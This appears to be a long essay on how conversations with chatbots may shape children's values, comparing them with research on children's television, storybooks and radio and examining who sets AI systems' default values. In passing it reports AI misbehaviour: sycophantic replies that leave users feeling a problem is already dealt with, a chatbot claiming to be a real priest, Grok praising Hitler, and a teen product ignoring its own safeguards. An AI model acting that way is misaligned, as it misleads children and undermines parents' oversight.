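A child who is attached to a chatbot doesn't necessarily spend less time with other people. She may be fond of it and still see her friends as often as before, or she may use it for hours out of boredom without caring about it. Researchers use the term "displacement" for the loss of time with other people, and it depends on what the child would otherwise have been doing. An hour with a chatbot may replace an hour with her brother or an hour of videos.

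Survey evidence on young users is mixed. Nearly a third of American teenagers told Common Sense Media in 2025 that they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. Yet in the same survey, 80% of those who used AI companions said they spent more time with real friends than with AI. Kim and colleagues cite research in which adolescents who turned to chatbots for emotional support were lonelier than those who didn't. A survey taken at a single point in time can't establish whether the chatbot made them lonely or whether they turned to it because they already were.

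*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. Following users over time gives somewhat better evidence of cause than a single survey, but these users chose for themselves whether to talk with a companion. A user whose friends had moved away could have less contact with people, feel worse and chat more without the chatbot causing any of it. Nearly two-thirds of the users dropped out, and the study was about Character.AI users in general, not children.

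Experiments have found less. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, though people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the experiment couldn't test whether having one at all makes people lonelier.

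Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, in which most participants discussed personal dilemmas with an AI 12 times. Those with a sycophantic AI spent as much time with other people as those with a neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Their willingness to ask people for advice was also closer to their willingness to ask the AI. The researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating.

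A further experiment by the same researchers suggests that sycophantic AI could displace conversations with other people without reducing the time spent with them. After one conversation about a personal problem, adults who had used a sycophantic AI felt more strongly than those who had used a neutral one that they had already talked about the problem enough. They also expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Both effects were small. If children respond similarly, the girl might still sit next to her friend every day but never bring up the secret, because the quarrel already feels dealt with. She might not tell her mother about it either, and would then miss the conversation that would have taught her most.

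### When a child has nobody safe to ask

Some children wouldn't have had that conversation anyway, so for them a fair comparison is between talking to a chatbot and talking to no one. A boy may be afraid of his father, or have no friend he trusts. Another child may be too embarrassed by something she did to admit it to anyone who knows her.

Talking privately to a chatbot could help a child who has done wrong. In her research, June Tangney distinguishes guilt about what one did, which tends to lead to making amends, from shame about the kind of person one is, which tends to lead to hiding or blaming others. An adult's anger can easily turn guilt into shame. A chatbot that hears a confession calmly, says plainly that the act was unfair and asks what could put it right might help the child face it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would fail if the chatbot excused the child instead.

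She could also practise what to say. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions. A rehearsal would be most useful if the chatbot played the friend realistically, so that the apology didn't always work. The same review describes a six-week study in which people who used a companion became less lonely than people who received no help, and felt more connected to their university. This is some evidence that a companion can support a person's social life, but the participants were at university, and doing better than no help doesn't show that a companion is as good as a friend.

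A chatbot may help most by encouraging a child to talk to another person. Both chatbots in Kim and colleagues' study encouraged the student to speak to the group, so even a very friendly chatbot can direct users to other people. In Dukić and colleagues' tests, Claude was the only system that consistently calmed the conversations, and in one example it suggested that the user talk to someone they trusted about a difficult subject.

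When a chatbot advises a child to talk to someone, it has to name the right person. One of the CARACAS messages was "Can you give me advice my parents don't need to know?" A child who has broken a neighbour's window probably should talk to her parents, and a chatbot that promised to keep her secret would be helping her avoid them. If a parent is hurting a child, telling her to talk to her parents could put her in danger, so the chatbot should direct her to a teacher, another relative or a children's helpline.

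## What television, stories and radio did to values

Nobody yet knows what values children who talk with chatbots will hold as adults, because no study has followed them for long enough. But researchers have studied children's television for more than half a century, and have also tested storybooks and radio dramas. Although none of that work involved a machine that replies to the child, it gives some idea of how much values change when a friendly character brings the same lesson to millions of homes, and of how such lessons go wrong.

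Many early experiments resembled Bandura's, but with kindness in place of aggression. Children watched a character help someone, then faced a similar situation themselves (described in a research review by Wilson, 2008). In 1975, Joyce Sprafkin and colleagues showed first-graders an episode of *Lassie* in which a boy rescues a puppy. The children then played a game for points towards a prize while hearing what they took to be dogs in distress. They could press a button to call for help, but only by giving up points. Children who had seen the rescue pressed it for longer than children who had seen an episode without one. They gave up points to help, but they did so within minutes of the programme, and their help closely matched what the boy had done.

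### How to read an effect size

Researchers combine such experiments by converting each result into an effect size, which doesn't depend on whether the study counted stickers, seconds or answers. One effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. If children who haven't watched a programme average 50 on a test of kindness, with a standard deviation of 10, and children who have watched it average 53, then d = (53 − 50) ÷ 10 = 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average viewer does better than about 62% of non-viewers. But the two groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen viewer would outscore a randomly chosen non-viewer only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect.

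Surveys usually give a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things have no linear relationship. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.3 corresponds to an r of about 0.15.

### Small effects, mostly soon after viewing

In 2005, Marie-Louise Mares and Emory Woodard combined 34 studies of prosocial television, meaning programmes that show behaviour such as helping, sharing or making friends. The studies covered 5,473 children. The average effect was about 0.27, close to the one in the worked example, and the effect was largest for altruism, such as giving things away. But children seldom saw such programmes in ordinary life. *Social Goals and the Media* describes a 1999 analysis in which Woodard found a social lesson in only four of the 20 sampled shows with the highest ratings among Americans aged 2 to 17.

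*Sesame Street* is the best-studied exception. *Effects of Sesame Street* (Mares and Pan, 2013) combined 24 studies of 10,596 children in 15 countries outside the United States. The average effect (d) across all outcomes, including letters, numbers and hygiene, was 0.29. For social reasoning and attitudes it was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27), which would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. This category included fair play, resolving conflicts and attitudes to other groups, such as Serbs and Albanians in Kosovo or people with HIV in Nigeria. It covered what children thought and said, so it didn't show whether Serbian and Albanian children played together.

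Sesame Workshop, which produces the programme, commissioned the analysis and 20 of the 24 studies. It gave Mares and Pan all the reports it had, whatever their quality or findings, and let them publish without restrictions. They had to leave out six other reports that lacked the necessary statistics, and those contained little evidence of better social attitudes.

In 2018, Sarah Coyne and colleagues reviewed 72 studies covering more kinds of media, including video games, with 17,134 participants of various ages. People who had more exposure to prosocial media were more helpful, more concerned for others and less aggressive. The effects were stronger on behaviour towards strangers than towards other people. They appeared for helping and prosocial thinking, but not for donating or volunteering. Prosocial media may therefore encourage people to be kind when the chance arises without leading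 them to give up money or time.

*Early exposure to aggressive and prosocial television content* (Swit, Gath and colleagues, 2026) reports that no later meta-analysis has updated that one. *Early Childhood Screen Use Contexts and Cognitive and Psychosocial Outcomes* (Mallawaarachchi, Burley and colleagues, 2024) is a broader synthesis of 100 studies of children under six. Children who spent more time watching programmes of any kind had very slightly worse emotional and social outcomes (r = −0.04), and those who watched content unsuitable for their age had somewhat worse outcomes (r = −0.11). These are correlations, and the outcomes were behaviour problems and social skills, which are only indirect signs of a child's values.

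### When children learn a different lesson

An average can hide lessons that failed completely. In 2008, Mares and Emily Acosta showed kindergarteners a ten-minute episode of *Clifford the Big Red Dog* in which the cartoon dogs meet a dog with three legs. According to the University of Wisconsin's *On Kids' TV, Get With the Program*, the dogs at first worry that being near him will make them ill, but befriend him once he tells them he only wants to be friends. An adult would see a lesson about disability. Bos's *Moral Comprehension of Picture Books* (2021) notes that many of the children only repeated parts of the plot when asked for the lesson. Others thought it was about infection. One child, quoted in Utne Reader's *Mixed Messages in Children's Television Programming*, said, "You should be careful . . . not to get sick, not to get germs."

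The structure of such stories makes this mistake easy. An episode about inclusion first has to show one character excluding another. UC Davis' *Moral Lessons in Children's Television Programs May Require Extra Explanation* gives the example of a 12-minute programme with nine minutes of bad behaviour and at most three of the solution. Educational programmes may teach unkindness in the same way. Iowa State University (2013) reports a study in which preschoolers who watched more of them became more relationally aggressive, meaning that they hurt others through friendships, for instance by leaving someone out. The result is a correlation, but the researchers offer the plausible explanation that young children notice the conflict and miss its resolution.

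A short explanation can help children learn a programme's moral lesson. Drew Cingel and colleagues added 30 seconds to an episode to state its message about inclusion in literal terms. Children aged four to six who saw this version had kinder intentions and stigmatised others less, and the benefit was greatest for those who were worst at working out what other people think. LaMonica (2023), in *Learning Manners or Misbehavior*, describes an earlier test of the same idea with 128 American children and episodes of *Arthur* and *Sagwa*. Without added explanations, neither episode made children more inclusive than an unrelated cartoon, and one made them less inclusive.

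Some programmes convey their message without anything added. In another *Arthur* episode, a main character experiences the world as someone with Asperger's syndrome does. The Conversation's *How Does Children's Programming Make the Moral of the Story Stick?* reports that watching it once made children better at taking another person's perspective and their moral judgements more nuanced. Cingel, who co-wrote the article, thinks concrete examples work best because children under about seven find it hard to apply an abstract lesson to their own lives.

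Storybooks have a similar problem when the characters are animals. Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea gave ten stickers each to 96 children aged four to six and let them share some with another child, according to Education Week (2017) and the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*. An adult then read a third of the children a story about sharing in which the characters were human, a third the same story with animals in the human roles, and a third a book about seeds. When the children got ten more stickers, those who had heard the human story gave more than before, and the other two groups gave less. Pacific Standard's *Anthropomorphized Animals Fail to Teach Altruism* points out that children may have been reluctant to give twice, in which case the animal story failed to prevent the decline rather than making them selfish. Children who saw the animals as similar to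 humans shared more.

Children may also understand a moral but see no reason to follow it. For *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues left children aged three to seven alone with a toy and told them not to peek. Most children find this hard. The experimenter then returned, read them a story and asked whether they had peeked. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which lying ends badly, did not reduce lying. The legend in which George Washington admits to cutting down a cherry tree, and his father praises him for it, did make children more truthful. When the researchers changed the ending so that George lied and was punished, children lied roughly as often as after an unrelated story, according to OnFiction (2014), a blog on the psychology of fiction.

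This supports Hoffman's view that fear is a poor way to teach children, but it isn't clear that the children came to value honesty. A child who confesses because George's father was pleased has learned that confessing can win approval. She may still lie to a teacher who gets angry at confessions. The researchers also tested the children only once, just after the story.

Older children are better at finding the moral of a story, but even a ten-year-old can miss it. In *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999) asked third-graders, fifth-graders and university students to identify the lessons of moral stories. Understanding improved with age, and differences in general reading comprehension didn't fully explain the improvement.

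### Television and radio across whole populations

Economists have compared places where a broadcast signal arrived with places where it didn't, and so learned what happens to a society when a programme reaches most of its homes. Laboratory studies can't show this, but researchers could adapt the economists' design to AI.

In 1969, about a third of Americans lived where they couldn't receive *Sesame Street*. In a 2019 paper, Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine compared children who were young enough to watch it before starting school with slightly older children, in counties with good and bad reception. The younger children in counties with good reception were more likely to be in the right school year for their age, especially boys and Black children. Kearney and Levine found little clear evidence that the programme affected the children's education or wages as adults. They did not measure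 values, so their study shows only that a television programme can change children's lives on a national scale, and that an early gain may be hard to detect decades later.

In Brazil, television influenced how many children women had, a choice closely tied to values. The Globo network's soap operas portrayed small families at a time when most Brazilian families were large. Among leading female characters under 50, 72% had no children and another 21% had one. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea reported in 2012 that women had fewer children once Globo reached their area. Their yearly chance of giving birth fell by about 5% of its average, and by more among poorer women. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name babies after soap characters, which suggests that the programmes influenced them, and not just the arrival of television sets.

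Robert Jensen and Emily Oster surveyed people in 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, as cable television reached 21 of them. In a 2009 paper, they reported that women in those 21 villages became less likely to call wife-beating acceptable or to say they wanted their next child to be a boy. The women also had fewer children and reported more say in household decisions. These changes came within about a year. Cable carried mostly entertainment that was not designed to teach, often about city families in which women had more freedom. Some women may have only learned from television which answers sounded modern, but that would not explain the fall in births.

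In Rwanda, Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran a true experiment, published in 2009, with adults who had lived through the genocide or its aftermath. For a year, some communities listened in groups to a radio soap opera about two villages in conflict that carried messages about prejudice, violence and healing, while others listened to a soap about health. The reconciliation drama changed listeners' sense of what people around them accepted on matters such as marriage between groups, trust and speaking up in disagreement, but it did little to change their personal beliefs. Their behaviour also changed. When a community received a stereo and tapes to share at the end, those who had followed the reconciliation drama discussed more openly how to manage them and were less inclined to leave the matter to a local official.

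If the same holds for children, a programme may change a child's behaviour by making her think everyone else now behaves that way, even before she agrees with it. The change could disappear when she moves to a school with different norms. She would not yet have internalized the norm, although children who follow a norm for years may eventually adopt it as their own. The Rwandan listeners heard the programme together and could see their neighbours laugh or nod, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the story from that of the audience.

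### What parents add

Parental mediation is what parents do about a child's media use. Researchers usually divide it into setting limits, watching together and active mediation, which means discussing what the child has seen. *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) combined 57 studies of how these practices relate to time spent on media, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. The associations were small but significant.

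A trial published in 2016 by Eric Rasmussen and colleagues suggests that what children learn from a programme can depend heavily on how often their parents discuss television with them. For two weeks, 127 American children aged two to six watched either ten episodes of *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, a cartoon about handling feelings and getting along with others, or a nature documentary. Those who watched the cartoon scored higher on empathy, recognising emotions and confidence in social situations, but only if their parents often talked with them about television. The researchers randomly assigned the programmes but not how much parents talked. Parents who discuss television probably discuss feelings and quarrels too, so the cartoon may have worked best for children whose parents were already teaching them the same things.

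Acting out a lesson can help children learn it, as can talking about it. In a field experiment that Wilson describes, kindergarteners watched *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, and some also rehearsed its lessons in role-play. When researchers tested them two to three days later, the role-play had made children more likely to help others.

Simply sitting beside a child may do less. Mallawaarachchi and colleagues found that young children who used screens with someone else did slightly better on language and other cognitive skills (r = 0.14), but they report no such association with social or emotional outcomes. Silent company could even do harm. In a Dutch experiment with 80 kindergarteners and first-graders, which LaMonica also describes, six-year-olds who sat with a classmate to watch a *Clifford* episode about inclusion were afterward less inclusive than children who hadn't seen it. Perhaps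 each child took the other's silence as approval of the unkindness on screen. But that group included few six-year-olds, and five-year-olds showed no such effect.

### The case for doubting all this

Sceptics point out that journals prefer positive results, so a meta-analysis of published studies will tend to overestimate an effect. They have made this case most forcefully about video games, where researchers have long disputed the effects of violence. In *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015), Christopher Ferguson combined 101 studies of children and adolescents, because earlier research had relied heavily on college students. Playing video games had a correlation of 0.06 with aggression and 0.04 with reduced prosocial behaviour. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences in aggression between children.

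Tobias Greitemeyer and Dirk Mügge had reached a more confident conclusion in *Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014), which covered 98 studies and 36,965 people of all ages. Violent games were associated with more aggression and less helping, and prosocial games with less aggression and more helping. They found this in experiments, surveys and studies that followed people over time, so the weaknesses of any one method can't easily explain it. But if journals reject null results whatever the method, the agreement between methods is weaker evidence.

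Publication bias is a weaker objection to the *Sesame Street* results, because three-quarters of the studies Mares and Pan used were internal reports that didn't need a journal's approval. But the producer paid for those reports, which may have biased them.

The lack of evidence for long-term effects is more serious. Swit and colleagues followed 5,338 children in New Zealand from age two to eight. Mothers named the programmes their two-year-olds watched most, and researchers counted kind and aggressive acts in about an hour of each of 22 shows. On average the shows contained 1.37 kind acts a minute and 0.28 aggressive ones. Children who watched the kinder programmes were no kinder at two, according to their mothers, and didn't become kinder over the next six years. Children who watched more aggressive programmes had more behaviour problems at two, but what they watched did not predict how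 their behaviour changed afterwards.

This study was large and had a long follow-up, but its design made any benefit from television hard to detect. Two-year-olds understand little of a plot, and Mares and Pan found the benefits of *Sesame Street* at ages three to five. The researchers also didn't know how long each child spent on each programme, or what the child watched at six. Such errors in measuring exposure usually make a real association look weaker. Mares and Pan describe one encouraging result for older viewers. Researchers contacted 570 adolescents about ten years after recording what they watched as young children. Those who had watched more *Sesame Street* at five had better science grades, read more for pleasure and had more positive attitudes towards achievement. Such attitudes are close to a value, but families who chose *Sesame Street* probably encouraged achievement in other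 ways.

Children's difficulties can also lead to more screen use. Dolan (2025), in *Study of 292,000 children finds screen use both predicts and follows emotional struggles*, reports a synthesis of 117 studies that followed children over time. Heavier screen use slightly predicted later emotional and behavioural difficulties, and children with such difficulties later used screens more. In Tech & Learning's *Screen Time Mostly Harmless in Small Doses, Suggests New Study*, a co-author of the synthesis said the team couldn't analyse educational content separately, so the results don't show how programmes designed to teach kindness affect children.

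Defenders of media effects reply that a small average effect can matter when the audience is enormous. Brookings' *Sesame Street* (2016) puts the programme's reach at 156 million children a month. If it lasts, an effect too small for any parent to notice could change how millions of children treat an outsider. The studies from Brazil and India give this argument some support, since the changes there showed up in birth rates. But their evidence on values comes from adults who watched for months or years, while the best evidence on children comes from tests soon after viewing.

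### Why chatbots may differ

Television has to teach through someone else's story, and when it fails, it is often because children can't connect that story with their own lives. A chatbot can talk about the child's own quarrel, so a girl who told her friend's secret doesn't have to work out that a lesson about a three-legged dog also applies to the girl she sits next to. A good conversation could therefore probably teach more than television research suggests.

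But personal details alone won't have that effect. In *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?* (Kruse, Faller and Read, 2020), putting a child's name into a story about sharing improved neither comprehension nor sharing. An AI that writes bedtime stories with the child as the hero may achieve little more, unless the story is also about something that has happened to her.

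A chatbot can also find out what a child has understood. Characters in *Blue's Clues* and *Dora the Explorer* ask a question, pause and carry on as if every viewer had answered correctly. According to The Conversation, even this improves young children's understanding. If a child told a chatbot that the lesson of *Clifford* was to avoid germs, it could ask her how the three-legged dog felt, as a parent might. This too should make a chatbot's effects larger than television's, for better or worse. If it agrees that sick-looking people are best avoided, it will confirm a mistake that a cartoon would only have left uncorrected.

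The makers of *Sesame Street* test episodes on preschoolers and re-edit or abandon those that children misunderstand. They dropped a 1992 episode about divorce for that reason. No company can test every reply a chatbot will give, and most replies have no moral purpose. Studies of programmes that specialists wrote to teach kindness will therefore tend to overestimate how much good a general-purpose assistant does. Indian cable television may be a closer comparison, because its influence came from entertainment that nobody planned as moral education.

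A private conversation should also have less influence than a broadcast on what a child believes everyone else thinks. The Rwandan listeners knew their neighbours had heard the same drama. A child who talks to a chatbot alone can rely only on what it tells her about her classmates' views. If radio changed behaviour mainly through perceived norms, a chatbot that only gives good advice may change behaviour less than radio did.

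The *Daniel Tiger* result is also a reason to expect less benefit from chatbots, because the programme helped only children whose parents often discussed television with them. Parents can discuss a chatbot's advice only if they know about it, and children's chats with it are usually private.

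## Which values the systems carry and who can set them

The writers of a children's programme choose its lesson, but a model generated the chatbot's statement to the girl that sharing her friend's secret was unfair. Nobody at the AI company wrote it, though several groups of people had influenced what the model was likely to say. Their combined choices produce the system's default values, the moral stance it takes when neither user nor parent has set one.

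| Stage | Who decides | Who can see the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | AI company | Mostly company staff |
| Feedback on answers | AI company, its raters and sometimes other models | Mostly company staff |
| Written principles | AI company | Anyone, if the company publishes them |
| Instructions for one product | Toy maker, app maker or school | Usually only that organisation |
| Parental settings | AI company picks the options, parents choose among them | Parents and often the child |
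| Memory of the child | Software, from what the child has said | Whoever uses the account, in part |

### From training text to written principles

A model learns moral language from text, so its training text includes most of the arguments of people who write a lot online. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, notes that only about 7% of the world's languages are well represented on the internet. A rule about hospitality that grandparents pass on by word of mouth may hardly appear in the training text. Companies also filter that text and rarely publish what they kept.

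The next stage, training on the answers people prefer, depends on whom the company asks. For a 2024 paper, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 models and rate the replies. Preferences differed enough that the choice of raters could change which model ranked highest. Some companies also have a model judge answers against written principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on such principles, then trained a model on the result. The public seldom gets such a say. Teenagers can also contribute through their conversations with a model. The setting that lets OpenAI use those conversations to improve its models is on by default, according to the company's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

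Written principles are the easiest stage for outsiders to examine. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Parents have no separate place in that order when a child is the user.

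Because the Spec is public, critics can see what changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found that OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which it had counted as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and a parent might well agree. But the Spec states aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

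One passage that Mowshowitz quotes is hard to apply to children. It says that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would undermine that person's agency. The model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but should leave the decision to the user. An adult already has commitments the model can appeal to, but a ten-year-old is still forming hers, so the considerations the model raises could affect which commitments she ends up with.

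### Instructions the family doesn't see

A company that builds a toy or tutor on someone else's model adds instructions that the model receives before every conversation. These can set a personality, ban topics or prescribe a point of view. Older toys banned topics with lists of blocked words. One was My Friend Cayla, the doll that later told children in an experiment that hitting was OK. Norwegian consumer advocates reported in 2016 that its Norwegian app blocked the words for "homosexual" and "atheism". A family would have noticed only that the doll avoided those subjects.

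It can be hard to tell which company is responsible for a language model's answer. In December 2025, NBC News tested Miiloo, a talking toy from the Chinese company Miriat. When asked about Taiwan, the toy replied that the island was an inalienable part of China. That answer could have come from the underlying model or from the toy maker's instructions, and a parent had no way to find out which.

A small change to a chatbot's instructions can have a large effect. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. The company blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions two months earlier, but families usually can't inspect the instructions for the products their children use.

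### Whose answers the models resemble

Researchers usually study default values by giving models surveys written for people. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from large international values surveys on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust in other people. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the three newest models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to those of people there for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories studied. For the rest, the instruction didn't help or made the match worse.

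The values a model expresses can also vary with the language of the conversation. Jackson Lu and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that GPT put more weight on relationships and the group when it answered in Chinese than in English. They found the same pattern in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. A bilingual child who describes a quarrel with a friend might therefore hear more about what she owes her friend in Chinese and more about her own feelings in English. That is a guess, because the researchers used psychological tests for adults rather than questions about children's quarrels.

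There are good reasons to doubt that such results describe anything stable. In another 2025 paper, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent cultural leanings changed with the format of the question. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and telling a model to represent a culture had erratic effects. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models answered a political questionnaire differently when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option.

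Studying real conversations avoids the artificial format of opinion surveys. Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a model to classify the values in about 308,000 conversations in which Claude had expressed some judgement. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of them, reframed those values in 7% and strongly resisted them in 3%. These figures come from a service that was open only to adults. If they hold for children, an AI will reinforce a child's values more often than it argues against them, and a survey of the model's own opinions will not show this.

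Surveys of models' values ask questions such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, but a nine-year-old is more likely to ask whether he has to invite a cousin who broke his bike. A model whose survey answers resemble those of Scandinavians could give him the same advice as his grandmother in Lagos, because most cultures agree that people should apologise for breaking a bike and that cousins matter. They may disagree about whether he can still refuse to invite the cousin. The reply also depends on the toy maker's instructions, any rules for minors and how he tells the story. Sachdeva found that models often reverse a moral judgement when the point of view changes. A better test would put the same children's quarrels, in several languages, to the products children use, but nobody seems to have published one.

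### What the companies say about minors

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treating teenagers neither as adults nor with condescension, and being transparent. ChatGPT should also take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The commitments favour some values, such as safety over a teenager's independence, but they don't settle whether it is worse to lie or to betray a friend.

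OpenAI added to these rules in August 2026. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings when talking with under-18s. These protections apply when account holders give an age of 13 to 17 or OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The ten-year-old with the fractions is below OpenAI's minimum age. If she used ChatGPT anyway, she would at best get rules meant for teenagers, and she might get the adult version if she had given a false birth date.

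Tests suggest that the company's product does not reliably follow the company's rules. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a group within Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The institute gets some of its funding from makers of the technologies it tests, but says it has full editorial independence.

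OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default on contested questions. They shouldn't adopt a particular perspective merely to please the user, but users and developers can explicitly ask for one. A religious school, for example, could tell a tutor built on one of these models to teach from the school's perspective.

Anthropic relies more on character than on rules. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks Claude to be a good and wise agent and to draw on the parts of human ethics that people with different views can broadly accept. On divisive political and social questions, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer an opinion. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, but other companies can build products for children on its models. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to adjust its replies when signs suggest the user is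 a minor, but not to guess age from weak evidence. Anthropic too divides authority among itself, the businesses that use its models and the users, and gives parents no separate role.

In 2025 Google began opening its chatbot, Gemini, to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts, and it advised those parents to explain that Gemini isn't human and can make mistakes. Google's published approach to contested subjects is to present several points of view unless the user asks for one. This may suit a teenager writing an essay better than a seven-year-old, who could take a list of views to mean that any answer is fine.

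The nonprofit Khan Academy avoids some of these problems by designing its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to steer pupils back towards schoolwork. Khanmigo might have answered the girl's message about her friend by returning to fractions. That would have kept the tutor's values out of the quarrel, but a pupil who had just admitted to hurting someone could take the change of subject as indifference. Khan Academy also lets parents and teachers read a child's conversations, which OpenAI does not.

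### What parents can set and what they ask for

Most parental controls for AI limit access, as television controls do. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main ones. Google's Family Link turns Gemini on or off, Apple and Microsoft let parents block AI features, and Amazon lets parents limit content and time on its Alexa service for children. These tools mainly determine whether, when and where a child can use AI, and have little effect on what it says about moral matters such as a broken promise.

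OpenAI offers more options. A parent whose account is linked to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or turn off voice, image generation or memory. Parents, but not teenagers, can also turn off the filter for sensitive content. But again, none of these settings lets a parent explain how the family thinks about lying, modesty or forgiveness. A parent could type that into the child's account as an ordinary user instruction, but the child could delete it.

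Teenagers can also undo some of the other settings. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, a teenager can disconnect a parent's account, though the parent then gets a notification. Parents can also schedule hours when new chats open in a mode that tutors instead of giving answers. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could leave this mode by deleting a short prefix from their message.

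Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 to learn what parents would prefer. They used a language model to write exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and four other parents helped them choose 12 that were realistic and seemed harmless at first. In one, a child wanted to get past a school's internet filter, and the chatbot suggested waiting until the child was at home. In another, a child wanted a really mean joke about a classmate. The 24 parents said what worried them, how they would change the reply and what they would want to know about it.

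The parents often worried more about the child than about the chatbot. Twenty suggested that the child might have harmful intentions, and 13 objected that the chatbot had missed the underlying reason for the request. When they described a better reply, 19 wanted it to correct the child's thinking, for instance by explaining what was wrong with the request, and 17 wanted it to ask about the child's reasons or offer emotional support. Fourteen wanted it to refuse or leave something out. One parent suggested telling the child who wanted to open a locked door without a key, "If the door is locked, there's a reason for it". These parents wanted something close to Hoffman's induction, although many of their explanations were about rules and danger rather than another person's feelings.

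Ten parents wanted the chatbot to refer the child to a parent or to the family's own guidance. Twenty wanted alerts about worrying messages, and 13, more often those with young children, wanted full transcripts. Current products only partly meet these wishes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* states that parents can't read a teenager's conversations and that the company notifies them only in limited safety situations. Even those alerts may not arrive, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received none when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent.

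The study counted how many parents brought something up, which doesn't measure what share of all parents would want it. It also used exchanges chosen because they were likely to cause concern, each with only one message and one reply. Parents who see a stranger's child asking for a cruel joke may demand stricter supervision than they would use at home. Of the 21 parents whose own child had used a chatbot, ten hadn't monitored it or changed its settings.

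Memory lets a system adapt to a child without anyone choosing a setting. OpenAI's new Spec explains how the model should use past conversations and saved memories to interpret what a user wants, and memory is on by default for teenagers in most places. If a girl complains about her mother every time they argue but never mentions the good days, the chatbot's memory will give a skewed picture of the family. If she shares a device, some of the memories may come from someone else. Figueiredo (2025), in *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, notes that families often share devices, which mixes up their profiles. After a seven-week study with 23 Brazilian children aged 9 to 11, parents and teachers, Figueiredo recommended separate profiles for children and material that they and their caregivers can select to suit their age and culture.

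### When a church or a state chooses

Some communities build their own systems instead of adjusting someone else's. Magisterium AI, from the company Longbeard, answers questions about Catholicism from Church documents and cites them, so readers can check where a moral claim comes from. But a religious chatbot can still teach inaccurately. In April 2024, the American group Catholic Answers launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which told users that it was a real priest and that they could baptise a baby in Gatorade. The group removed its priestly title within days. These examples show that a community can choose an AI's values, but both systems were for the general public, so they don't show how children respond.

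Cultural fit can help children learn. Samantha Finkelstein and colleagues reported in 2013 that children who spoke African American Vernacular English reasoned better about science with a virtual classmate who spoke it too. But that older, scripted system matched the children's dialect, not their values.

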